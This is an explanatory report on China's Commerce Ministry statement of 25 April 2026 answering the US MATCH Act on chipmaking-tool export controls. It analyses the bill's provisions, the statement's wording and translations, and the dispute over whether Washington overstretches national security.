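# China's Commerce Ministry response to the MATCH Act, April 2026

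## The bill and the committee vote that China answered

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is a bill in the US Congress that would press America's allies to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China as tightly as America does. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026. Three days later China's Ministry of Commerce, which runs the country's trade policy and most of its export controls, responded in a short written statement. It accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far, warned of damage to global chip supply chains and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese firms. In early December 2026 the bill was still before Congress, as a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

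An export control forbids selling certain goods, software or services abroad, or requires a licence to do so. American controls on chipmaking already apply to American firms, and most of the MATCH Act's new provisions would affect Dutch and Japanese firms.

### The machines and who makes them

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, deposition tools lay down a thin film, lithography machines print a pattern on it with light, and etching tools cut away the parts the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines measure the result and look for defects. Firms from three countries supply most of the advanced tools. ASML, in the Netherlands, dominates lithography, with Nikon and Canon of Japan far behind. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, competes with the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research in etching and deposition, and KLA, also American, specialises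 in measurement.

Lithography is the hardest of these steps to master. The width of the finest line a machine can print is roughly proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by the numerical aperture of its lens. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. Immersion DUV machines add a film of water between the lens and the silicon, which raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35, so the same light prints lines about a third finer. China cannot buy the newer machines that use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, so immersion DUV is the most advanced lithography it can still get.

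A single exposure on an immersion machine is too coarse for the smallest features of a modern AI chip. Fabs get round this by multi-patterning, in which they split the pattern for one layer into two or more coarser patterns and print them one after another, slightly offset. This takes longer and spoils more chips, but it lets fabs make AI chips on machines a generation behind the frontier, which is why those machines matter so much. The day before the vote, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that allied firms can still sell China older lithography machines capable of producing AI chips (CNAS, 2026).

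Servicing is the maintenance, spare parts, software updates and engineering help that keep installed tools working. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes it as constant work. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate tools, swap parts and do preventive maintenance. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this at China's advanced fabs, but the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service even machines they can no longer sell there. Some experts cited in the newsletter think the tools would stop working within a year without this help.

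That estimate may well be too high. As ChinaTalk also points out, most of the engineers who do the work in China are Chinese, many are subcontractors, and they would still be there if ASML left. Parts are a bigger problem. A DUV machine uses up its excimer laser, the light source, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, might fill the gap, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the trade. China has its own etching and deposition tools at or near the level that advanced chips require, though not yet enough of them. It has no comparable tools for lithography. If the ASML machines failed, advanced chipmaking in China might stop for some years, according to ChinaTalk.

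### American controls since 2022

The United States introduced sweeping controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces export rules, then tightened them about once a year, and in 2023 Washington reached an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan to bring their rules closer to its own. The tightening stopped under President Trump, and ChinaTalk counts no substantive update since December 2024. In January 2026, the administration loosened the curbs on finished chips after long arguments over whether Nvidia might sell China its H200 processor. All of these controls are executive branch rules, which a president can relax without asking Congress, but a statute would remove that option, at least for chipmaking tools.

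### What the bill would do

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April with ten cosponsors, five from each party. The bill alarmed toolmakers at home and abroad. Baumgartner then offered a narrower replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), and the committee worked from that text. Karen Freifeld of Reuters, who saw the replacement before the vote, quoted an expert who called the original a "runaway train". The committee also adopted another Baumgartner amendment by voice vote, so the bill it sent on may differ from the substitute in some details.

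Much of the press coverage gives the terms of the first version of the bill. The Next Web, for instance, linked the April vote to a 150-day deadline and a ban on servicing, neither of which is in the substitute.

| | As introduced, 2 April | Substitute, 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| First official review of tools and plants | within 60 days | within 90 days |
| Time for allies to match US rules | 150 days | 240 days |
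| One-time extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Export licences for the listed tools and plants | policy of denial | presumption of denial |
| Servicing at the listed plants | licence needed, policy of denial | licence needed |
| Chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Expiry | after five years | after five years |

The 27 March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), posted on the website of cosponsor Representative Maggie Goodlander, already included the 60-day review that was in the version introduced a week later. The draft does not show what the committee approved.

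The substitute would require the Commerce and State Departments, in coordination with Defense and Energy, to draw up two lists within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

One list covers "key chokepoint" tools and components. A tool belongs on it if no country of concern (China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, though others can be added) makes an equivalent in high volume and of comparable quality to the market leader's. The list must also include, at a minimum, certain entries from the Commerce Department's existing control list, which is how it covers immersion DUV machines. The version introduced in April explicitly covered all immersion machines "regardless of overlay", meaning how accurately a machine aligns one layer with the next. The substitute uses the cross-reference instead, but according to Freifeld, the effect is still a new countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines.

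The amended bill no longer names cryogenic etching tools as a category. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make these tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. The change looks like a concession to industry, though perhaps a small one, since Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* argues that existing controls already kept the tools from Chinese chipmakers.

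The other list covers plants, called "covered facilities" in the version of 2 April and "key semiconductor manufacturing facilities" in the substitute. A plant in China qualifies if it makes advanced chips, which the Commerce Department defines, roughly, as processors of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, flash memory with 128 or more layers, and dense working memory. The list would also include plants already restricted under the US defence act for 2023, which the bill cross-references. These belong to SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's leading maker of processors to order, and the memory makers CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) and YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies). Every Chinese maker of chipmaking tools is on the list too.

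The April version named Huawei, the telecoms and chip design company, and Hua Hong, another contract chipmaker, but the substitute does not. The change helps them less than it appears to, because a Huawei plant that made advanced chips would still be covered on that ground. The substitute dropped much broader coverage, which would have included any plant the named companies had ever owned and the plants of firms with which they had even a joint research agreement.

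The bill would require American officials to try diplomacy first, starting talks with the allies at once and reporting to Congress after 120 days on their progress and on what further incentives might help. By day 240 the officials would have to certify that every allied supplier country had matched the American controls, or send Congress a list of those that had not. The Commerce Secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, but only if the State, Defense and Energy Secretaries agreed and an ally was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps".

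Without that certification, the Commerce Secretary would have to act alone, in three ways:

- Tools on the chokepoint list, when they come from a country that has not matched the US rules, would need an American licence for any destination in China, and officials would start from a presumption that the answer is no.
- Servicing at a listed plant would need a licence as well, for practically any tool.
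- Sales to the listed plants from those countries would stop, and this covers every item within reach of US export rules, whether or not it is on the chokepoint list.

The servicing clause is less clear than the other two. Freifeld reported that servicing applications would no longer face a policy of denial, and the operative clause in the House substitute does require only a licence. But a later clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and it comes directly after a clause on exports that sets a presumption of denial. The phrase could mean the same standard as for exports, which would presume denial for servicing too, or the same standard in Washington as in The Hague and Tokyo. The clause's effect would depend heavily on which reading the Commerce Department chose.

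The United States relies mainly on the foreign direct product rule to require licences for machines that a Dutch company makes and ships from the Netherlands. Under this rule, it claims control over goods made abroad if their makers used certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from it. A separate rule covers foreign goods that contain American parts, usually once those parts exceed a quarter of the value. The substitute extends both rules to cover foreign items with any controlled American content, and those containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Chip designers almost everywhere use American software, so probably few, if any, modern machines with electronics would be exempt.

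The Commerce Secretary could also restrict what foreign toolmakers may do with essential American components, such as light sources, or remove the exemptions that allied countries now have. A third option is to use General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that forbids anyone to service, finance or otherwise deal with an item knowing that it is involved in a breach of US export law. The heads of the foreign toolmakers would get letters setting out their obligations and the penalties. According to ChinaTalk, a company that defied the rules could in theory face fines, seizure of assets and the loss of American technology, but the administration probably would not go much beyond the bare minimum in practice.

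Accounts of the bill often skip its limits. Existing plants in China owned by companies from outside the countries of concern, such as the memory factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, would be exempt from the countrywide controls, and making advanced chips would not put them on the list of key plants. Once an ally adopted matching rules, Washington could lift its own controls on goods from that country, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk's description of the controls as carved in stone and "almost immutable" seems too strong, even if the act would outlast the current presidency.

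A companion bill, S. 4281, is before the Senate. Its sponsors are Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, and Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, is a cosponsor. The bill is gentler in tone than the House version and calls a diplomatic agreement, with "positive incentives" for the allies, the most sustainable path. It keeps the 60-day review from the first House version. In June, Baumgartner offered the House bill again as an amendment to the House's defence bill, Rules Committee Print 119–33 (2026), with the 240 days unchanged.

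### The sponsors' case

"Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," said Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, adding that it probably would not be able to for years. The committee published his remarks in a press release on the day of the vote, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

Taken literally, this claim is wrong. China makes older kinds of chips in large numbers, and its own etching and deposition tools are good. A few lines later, the committee's release makes a narrower claim, that China's production of advanced AI chips depends on American and allied technology, which is well founded for lithography. But a ban on sales would still leave China with every machine it has already bought. Mast's prediction could come true within a few years only if the limits on servicing had a strong effect, and nobody seems to know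 how strong it would be.

Baumgartner spoke of closing "back doors" through which the Chinese Communist Party could acquire the tools to leap ahead, and of America and its allies moving "in lockstep". The senators argued that adversaries should not be able to buy chokepoint equipment that they cannot build themselves (Office of Sen. Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). This matches the definition in the House text, under which the controls would be widest where China is weakest, and tools outside the guaranteed minimum would no longer qualify for the list as Chinese toolmakers catch up.

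The sponsors also make a commercial argument. Current rules mostly target particular Chinese companies. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group that endorsed the bill, says this lets Beijing evade the rules through front companies and leaves American toolmakers facing tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. Countrywide controls would address both complaints. The bill also bars the Commerce Secretary from using the extension in a way that harms American firms' technological lead over allied companies, and it does not require controls that would bind American firms but not their foreign rivals.

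The bill reflects a belief that advanced chips will decide who leads in AI, and that AI will decide much else. The opening section of the House substitute states that applications such as AI are transforming military affairs and the balance of power, and that America and its allies have an advantage in the underlying technologies, including the equipment for making advanced chips. FDD Action, writing about the version with the 150-day deadline, said the bill would deny China the tools it needs to contest American leadership in AI from 2027 onward. Under the substitute's 240-day deadline, a bill that became law at the end of 2026 would not bind the foreign toolmakers until the second half of 2027.

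### The vote of 22 April

The committee approved all 22 measures it considered that day. In its press release, it called the session the largest significant export control markup in the history of Congress (a markup is a meeting where a committee amends bills and votes on them). Committee approval only sends a bill to the full House.

Most of the votes were close to unanimous, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). With eight members against it, the MATCH Act was the third most contested item on the list. Several of the other bills would make existing controls bite harder:

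- H.R. 5853 raises the civil penalties for breaking export rules (44–0).
- H.R. 8202 gives the government ten years to bring a case (44–0).
- H.R. 6322 rewards and protects whistleblowers (43–1).
- H.R. 4505 puts more export control officers abroad (41–3).
- H.R. 8169 speeds up changes to the Entity List, the main US blacklist of foreign companies (44–0).

Another bill, H.R. 8283, is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the key features of closed American AI models, and H.R. 8287 orders a study of whether the chip controls on China are working. Somewhat oddly, the committee voted for that study on the same day as the MATCH Act. A few measures had little to do with restrictions, including H.R. 6996, which promotes exports of American AI systems, and H.R. 5543, which calls for a report on threats to the Baltic states.

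This package did not include the Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of AI chips. The committee had approved that bill four weeks earlier, on 26 March (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

China had objected to the MATCH Act before the committee met. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, told Reuters in mid-April that the United States was overstretching the concept of national security and coercing other countries into a "technological blockade". He said China would follow developments closely and safeguard its interests.

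## What the ministry said on 25 April

China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) published its response on Saturday 25 April as a written answer to a single question. The English text is on the ministry's website under the heading "Spokesman's Remarks". Neither the spokesperson nor the questioner is named. The questioner mentions the committee's vote and asks for China's comment. The spokesperson replies in four sentences, about eighty words in English.

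The ministry probably gave its answer only in writing. *China-US MATCH Act* (2026), a video report by the Chinese state broadcaster's news agency, CCTV+, opens with a screenshot of the text on the ministry's website and otherwise shows file footage of the ministry building, the US Capitol and chip factories. By 12:02 p.m., the state newspaper China Daily had published a report by Zhong (2026), *China vows to protect Chinese companies against US export control bills*.

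### The four sentences

In the first sentence, the spokesperson says only that China has noted the vote. In the second, the spokesperson says that China opposes, on principle, "overstretching the concept of national security" wherever it occurs, and the abuse of export controls. Overstretching means treating ordinary economic rivalry as a security matter, while abuse concerns what a government then does with its licensing powers. The spokesperson never mentions the United States in the answer, although the press reported it as an attack on Washington, so the target is clear only from the question that comes before it.

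In the third sentence, the spokesperson warns that "should the relevant bills be enacted into law", they would gravely harm the rules of world trade and unsettle the semiconductor "industrial and supply chains". Chinese officials routinely use the two terms together. An industrial chain is the whole sequence of industries behind a product, from raw materials onward, and a supply chain is the flow of goods between particular firms. The spokesperson does not say which bills are "relevant". Some of the 22 that the committee approved, such as the study of the chip controls, are very unlikely to cause disruption.

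In the last sentence, the spokesperson promises that China will "closely monitor the legislative process", assess the effect on its interests and "decisively take necessary measures" to protect the lawful rights of Chinese enterprises. The "should" of the previous sentence does not carry over, so read strictly, the ministry promised to act whether or not the bills become law. The order of the verbs (monitor, assess, take measures) suggests that any measures would come at the end of the process, and most readers probably took the pledge as conditional. But the wording allows China to act before Congress has finished, or to do nothing, since the ministry decides what is necessary.

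### The translations

"Overstretching" almost certainly translates 泛化国家安全概念, literally "to generalise the concept of national security". The ministry used this phrase within a week of the MATCH Act statement, in an answer about new restrictions from the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The Chinese text of that answer is in a weekly trade bulletin from a Shenzhen city agency, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), and the official English version, MOFCOM (2026), translates the phrase as "overstretched the concept of national security". A rough translation of the MATCH Act answer, GMT8 Press' *Spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answers questions from reporters*, has "generalized national security concerns". It also garbles the bill's name, which suggests that a machine translated it directly from the Chinese.

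The state news agency Xinhua used the word "over-extension" in a report that China Daily published as *China warns against US export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026). Zhong, also writing for China Daily, used "overuse". Both words mean that Washington applies a legitimate idea too widely.

The Reuters version changes the sense. In the report carried by Malay Mail, China opposes any abuse of export controls "under the pretext of overstretching national security". This merges the ministry's two complaints, and the word "pretext" adds a charge of bad faith, since a government can stretch a concept too far while sincerely believing in the danger. The phrase is also slightly garbled, because the pretext would have to be national security itself. The charge of bad faith is close to the ministry's general view, but the ministry did not make it on 25 April. At a press briefing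 in June, the spokesperson He Yongqian said that the United States had repeatedly abused export controls "in the name of national security", according to the Xinhua report *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (闫, 2026).

The English versions also differ slightly in strength. In the official English, the bills would "severely undermine" the trade order but only "disrupt" the chip supply chain, where Xinhua has "significantly disrupt" and Zhong has "severely disrupt". The Chinese probably has an adverb before both verbs, which would make its warning about supply chains a little stronger than the ministry's own translation. In June, He used a similar sentence, which 黄 and 谢 (2026) quote in *商务部回应美所谓封堵芯片“监管漏洞”等热点问题* with 严重 ("severely") before each verb.

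Zhong also writes that China would take "all necessary measures", where the official text has only "necessary measures". "All" sounds more menacing, but the ministry has long used it. In May 2020, it promised "all necessary measures" in response to a US rule aimed at Huawei (Ouyang and Ma, 2020, *US' export control 'abuse' panned*).

MLex's *China opposes US MATCH Act, warns of global trade disruption, countermeasures* (2026) makes the change most likely to mislead, replacing "necessary measures" in its headline with "countermeasures", a word the ministry avoided. MLex is a news service for lawyers and compliance staff, and its summary below the headline correctly uses "necessary measures". In Chinese official usage, "countermeasure" (反制措施) has a specific meaning. The ministry keeps a countermeasures list of foreign organisations, which it can add or remove under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions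 Law. "Necessary measures" could include that, but it could also mean subsidies for Chinese toolmakers or a complaint to the World Trade Organization.

The state outlet CGTN (2026) also got the stage of the bill wrong. It began its report by saying that the House of Representatives had passed the bill, then attributed the vote to the committee in the next sentence.

### What the spokesperson left out

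The spokesperson named no measure, deadline, company or law. ASML and Tokyo Electron do not appear, and neither do the Dutch and Japanese governments.

The spokesperson also did not object to the bill's extraterritorial reach, meaning its application of American law to conduct abroad. Chinese officials usually call this "long-arm jurisdiction", and the MATCH Act is more open to that criticism than most bills because it is aimed mainly at foreign toolmakers. The ministry could easily have raised the objection, since China's embassy in Washington had complained of coercion before the vote. It may have wanted to keep the Dutch and Japanese governments out of a public dispute while both could still resist the bill, but this is a guess, as the ministry has given no explanation.

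The spokesperson's answer about the MATCH Act also made no demands. It did not mention the two countries' presidents or the trade truce, the autumn 2025 arrangement under which each side suspended some of its restrictions for a year. In the answer about the FCC, which the Shenzhen bulletin reprints, the ministry urged the United States to withdraw the restrictions and said they went against the consensus between the presidents. The answers may differ because the FCC, a US government agency, had already adopted its measures, subject to public comment, while the MATCH Act was only a bill that a congressional committee had recommended. The US president had not signed it, so it was difficult to accuse him of breaking his word.

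### How much weight a spokesperson's answer carries

The statement is vague partly because of its form, a written text called 答记者问 ("answering reporters' questions"). The ministry posts these texts to put a position on record, and the question is largely a formality that officials may well write themselves. In the spoken version, a named spokesperson takes questions at the ministry's regular press conference, as He did on 4 June. Both forms are official but place no legal duty on anyone. Foreign governments and companies read them closely for signs of what may follow.

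The ministry imposes duties through numbered documents, issued as announcements (公告) or orders (令). It had published one of each the day before it responded to the MATCH Act, and the Shenzhen bulletin summarises both.

Announcement No. 20 of 2026 put seven European organisations, including the Belgian gunmaker FN Herstal and the German defence electronics firm Hensoldt, on China's export control list. It cites the Export Control Law and the regulations on dual-use items, which are goods with both civilian and military uses. Chinese exporters may no longer send such items to the seven, and foreigners may not pass on items of Chinese origin to them. The announcement took effect on publication, and dealings already under way had to stop at once. An exporter with a special need must apply to the ministry. Order No. 1, issued on the same day under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, lifted countermeasures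 against two banks in the European Union after the EU dropped its sanctions on two Chinese banks.

The ministry's 25 April answer on the MATCH Act included no document number, legal basis, target or effective date, so it imposed no new requirements on Chinese exporters or ASML.

When the ministry does act, its spokesperson explains the action. On 2 May, the ministry issued Announcement No. 21, which forbade compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners, and the spokesperson answered a question about it four days later. In August, the ministry retaliated against the United States and published the spokesperson's explanation the same day. Below the text of that explanation, *商务部新闻发言人就对美国联邦通信委员会、美国土安全部系列涉华消极措施实施反制答记者问* (2026), on Xinhua's Chinese website 新华网, lists documents that put the retaliation into effect, including two numbered orders and two numbered announcements.

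The Shenzhen agency seems to have seen little in the April statement for exporters to act on. Its 27 April issue covered the committee vote and reprinted a ministry answer about a proposed EU law, but neither that issue nor the next included the ministry's answer on the MATCH Act. This is weak evidence, since the editors may have run out of space.

### Which phrases are standard

The ministry gave a much more pointed response than this one in May 2025, after the US Commerce Department issued guidance warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export rules. That guidance was already out, so there was no legislative process to watch. The ministry called it "unilateral bullying and protectionism" and said it deprived other countries of their right to develop advanced computing chips, according to a Xinhua report that China Daily published as *China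 calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025). The ministry also accused Washington of using export controls to "suppress and contain China", and said that enforcing the American bans could fall under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, as Crouse (2025) reported in *China Accuses US of ‘Typical Acts of Unilateral Bullying’*.

Both statements allege abuse of export controls and harm to global semiconductor industrial and supply chains. This language is standard, as is the promise to protect the lawful rights of Chinese firms, which the ministry was already making over Huawei in 2020. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from it about China's view of the MATCH Act in particular.

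In the April text, the "should" clause and the promises to monitor the legislative process and assess its impact reflect that the bill has not passed. The text describes the damage conditionally, whereas the ministry used the present tense in May 2025. The ministry's answer about the FCC, whose measures were still open to comment, has nearly the same conditional sentence, with communications and electronics in place of semiconductors. The ministry seems to have a template for unfinished measures.

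The bill's early stage can explain only a small part of what the ministry left out in April 2026. The ministry did not use the word "bullying", mention other countries' rights or refer to the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. China has used harsher language about unfinished legislation before. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that when the full House passed a bill in March 2024 to force the sale of TikTok or ban it, Chinese officials accused Washington of a "bandit" mentality and promised "all necessary measures". The comparison is not quite fair, because the MATCH Act had cleared only a committee.

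A better comparison is the ministry's response, also in April 2026, to a draft revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU shut "high-risk suppliers" out of supply chains in 18 sectors. MOFCOM announced that it had sent formal comments to the European Commission on 17 April. The spokesperson listed the trade rules that the draft might break and the provisions that China wanted deleted, and said China would have to take "countermeasures" if the EU enacted the law and used it to discriminate against Chinese firms. Like the MATCH Act, the revision was still a draft, so the ministry had no rule against using the word "countermeasures" before a law was final.

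The ministry used the word against the United States in November, when it responded to a US rule on remote access to advanced chips that had already been released, but only for the case that the United States persisted, according to 每经网's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026). In April, it had responded to the MATCH Act with the phrase "necessary measures" instead.

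## The charge that Washington overstretches national security

China's Commerce Ministry objects that the United States invokes national security for measures that security does not require. This objection implies that the concept has a proper scope. The ministry does not deny that a state may restrict trade to protect itself, and Chinese law gives the ministry that power.

Chinese officials use the phrase to make three different complaints. The first is that security is a pretext for holding back a commercial rival. The second is that the controls go further than the threat would justify, even if the threat is real. The third is that the United States has no right to bind firms in other countries, even if its controls are proportionate to the threat.

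On 25 April the ministry accused Washington only of "overstretching" national security, which means extending the concept too far. Other Chinese officials have gone further. In May, as President Trump arrived in Beijing, the foreign ministry linked the MATCH Act to "malicious blocking and suppression" of Chinese industry, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*. In November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the US rule on remote access to chips "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", quoted in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

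China set out all three complaints most fully in December 2022, when it challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In the filing, which Jaffe (2026) discusses in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, China alleged that Washington controls civilian goods "to preserve its technology edge", that the October 2022 rule stretches export controls "to an extreme", and that it "compels other Members to follow suit".

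### Is security a pretext?

The Chinese case starts from what Americans say about their own controls. The 2018 US export control statute lists leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing among the country's policy goals, and China quoted that passage at the WTO. The MATCH Act's supporters have since made more statements that China could cite. The House Foreign Affairs Committee presented the bills of 22 April as a way to ensure that America "continues to lead in the AI Arms Race". The March House draft gives a "level global playing field", a commercial aim, as one reason for working with allies.

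Six days before the vote, the House Select Committee on China, which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published its own case for the bill, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). The report opens with the chokepoints that will decide whether China achieves "durable leadership" in AI. None of the eight findings in its summary concerns a military use of chips. The committee also objects to sales of Nvidia's H200 processor to China partly on grounds of industrial supply, because each one uses up memory and packaging capacity that American data centres need.

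The American reply relies on military-civil fusion, a Chinese state policy of pooling technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. If a commercial fab also serves the army, controlling its tools is a security measure, even if most of its chips go into phones. The March draft names fifteen Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers as "especially crucial" to military-civil fusion and says they warrant comprehensive controls. It offers no evidence about any of them and puts the claim in a "sense of Congress" section, which states an opinion and has no legal force.

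Jaffe cites better evidence, a Reuters report from January 2024 that the Chinese military had acquired commercial Nvidia chips despite the controls. A military willing to get around the controls for American chips would presumably also take Chinese ones of similar quality. Jaffe also quotes Matthew Axelrod, then the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, who said in December 2024 that new controls were meant to impede China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction programmes and its ability to repress human rights.

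The hardest fact for Washington to explain is its decision in January 2026 to consider licences for the H200. The House Select Committee on China cited press reports that more than 400,000 of these chips could reach leading Chinese AI firms. A government that saw advanced AI chips in Chinese hands as a grave danger would hardly allow sales on that scale, even with volume caps and testing. But that decision was the administration's, and the select committee wants Congress to restrict such sales too, so the bill's supporters are at least consistent. A respectable argument also exists for controlling tools more strictly than chips, because Washington can stop chip sales at any time, but a fab that already has the tools can keep producing chips.

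American motives are clearly mixed, but nothing here shows that the security motive is false, as it would have to be if it were a pretext. Many of the bill's supporters probably find it hard to separate security from leadership in AI, because they expect AI leadership to bring military power.

### Do the controls go too far?

In its WTO filing, China contrasts the roughly 2,800 items on the American control list with about 1,800 under international arrangements. The comparison does not prove much, because a single entry can cover one chemical or a whole class of machines, and the international lists include only items that many governments have agreed to control.

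The bill's definition of a chokepoint tool gives China a stronger argument. The definition is based on whether China depends on foreign suppliers for the tool, regardless of what chips the tool can make. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "too far", particularly because they cover technologies that cannot be used to manufacture AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026).

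American supporters answer that narrower controls have failed, and the select committee makes this case by comparing two kinds of lithography. In 2019, the first Trump administration and the Dutch government kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of all of China, and China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. With immersion DUV machines, the allies restricted only certain plants, and most others could still buy them. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

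Those sales do not show that buyers diverted the machines to forbidden uses. Many of the machines make ordinary chips, and some Chinese fabs were probably stocking up because they expected tighter controls. The select committee's evidence on inspection is more persuasive. American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to check where a tool is, which may take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff then escort them on the visit. New plants may also get their machines before officials add them to the US Entity List. Huali Microelectronics was reportedly preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai while it was still absent from the list.

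China is partly responsible for the breadth of the controls it complains about, because licences tied to a particular use need reliable inspection and Beijing makes inspection difficult.

#### A machine that makes chips for cars and for AI

Chipmakers use immersion machines to make many mid-range chips unrelated to AI, such as control chips for cars. With multi-patterning, the same machines can also print the layers of an AI processor, and a Chinese buyer could move a machine to another plant or change what it makes.

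If the allies had not matched the American rules, the company would face the substitute's presumption of denial. The risk of diversion gives officials a real reason to refuse, but a total ban is a heavy response. A licence with conditions on location and use might be enough if inspectors could check them. Much would depend on how readily the Commerce Department let applicants overcome the presumption.

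An existing foreign-owned car chip plant in China would be exempt and could buy the same machine. The exemption has a security reason, since a Korean or European owner is less likely to hand the machine to SMIC, but it also protects foreign companies from Chinese competitors making an identical product. It at least shows that Congress does not regard the machine's presence in China as the danger in itself.

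The diversion argument fails for a tool that cannot help make an advanced chip. Weapons use older chips too, but restricting tools on that basis would justify restricting almost any factory. China and the Dutch minister have the stronger case on such tools, and Congress could address their objection by adding a test of what the tool can make.

#### The machine sold years ago

If ASML sold SMIC a machine in 2018 with all the required licences, SMIC would have paid for equipment that should last for decades and expected ASML to support it. Cutting off spare parts would impose a heavy loss on SMIC for a purchase that was legal at the time.

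But servicing a machine is also a new supply, and what the plant makes now matters more than the terms of the old sale. The select committee cites a Financial Times report from December 2025 that Chinese fabs had used second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to keep making 7-nanometre chips for phones and AI. If a government may refuse to sell a new machine for that purpose, it is hard to see why it must allow the repair of an old one.

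The servicing rule applies only at listed plants, so it is better targeted than the countrywide limits on sales, though it may look harsher. It is still broad in places, covering tools for older products and the plants of Chinese toolmakers. It might also miss the conduct the Financial Times reported, because Washington would struggle to stop Chinese engineers from fitting second-hand parts.

The select committee discusses servicing under the heading "What China Must Steal". It says it uses "steal" in a "broader strategic sense" that includes conduct existing law does not clearly cover. Even in that sense, describing the maintenance of a lawfully bought machine as theft is a fair example of the overstretching China objects to.

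### Can Washington bind a Dutch company?

International law allows a state to regulate mainly what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do abroad. Lawyers also recognise some authority over foreign conduct that threatens a state's security or has serious effects inside its borders, but they disagree about how far this goes. When a Dutch company ships a machine from the Netherlands to Shanghai, territory and nationality both give authority to the Dutch government.

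Washington relies instead on the American technology that went into making the machine, which is the basis of the foreign direct product rule. The defence is roughly contractual: nobody has to use American technology, and anyone who does accepts its conditions. That is reasonable for a major component sold under a licence, but much less so under the March draft's threshold of "more than zero percent" controlled American content, or for a machine that contains a chip presumably designed with American software. Toolmakers cannot realistically avoid links like these, so it is hard to say they have agreed to those conditions.

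Washington would be making a smaller legal claim if it used the bill's option of restricting essential American components, such as a light source, and not the finished machine, because it would be regulating its own exports. The practical result for ASML might be much the same. Jaffe leaves the legality of controls with extraterritorial effects to further research, and no WTO panel has ruled on China's complaint about them.

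#### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government has objected to the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise". Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. Sjoerdsma said the United States is not the master of Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters, according to *正听丨美MATCH法案的“胁迫式封锁”不得人心* (Hu, 2026), a commentary in the state-run Science and Technology Daily. Sjoerdsma also told parliament that the Netherlands would try to stop the law from taking effect even if Congress adopted it.

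On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which draws on reporting by POLITICO. Several ministers raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He added that Europe had effective controls, with "no leakage", and was ready to work more closely with Washington on an equal footing.

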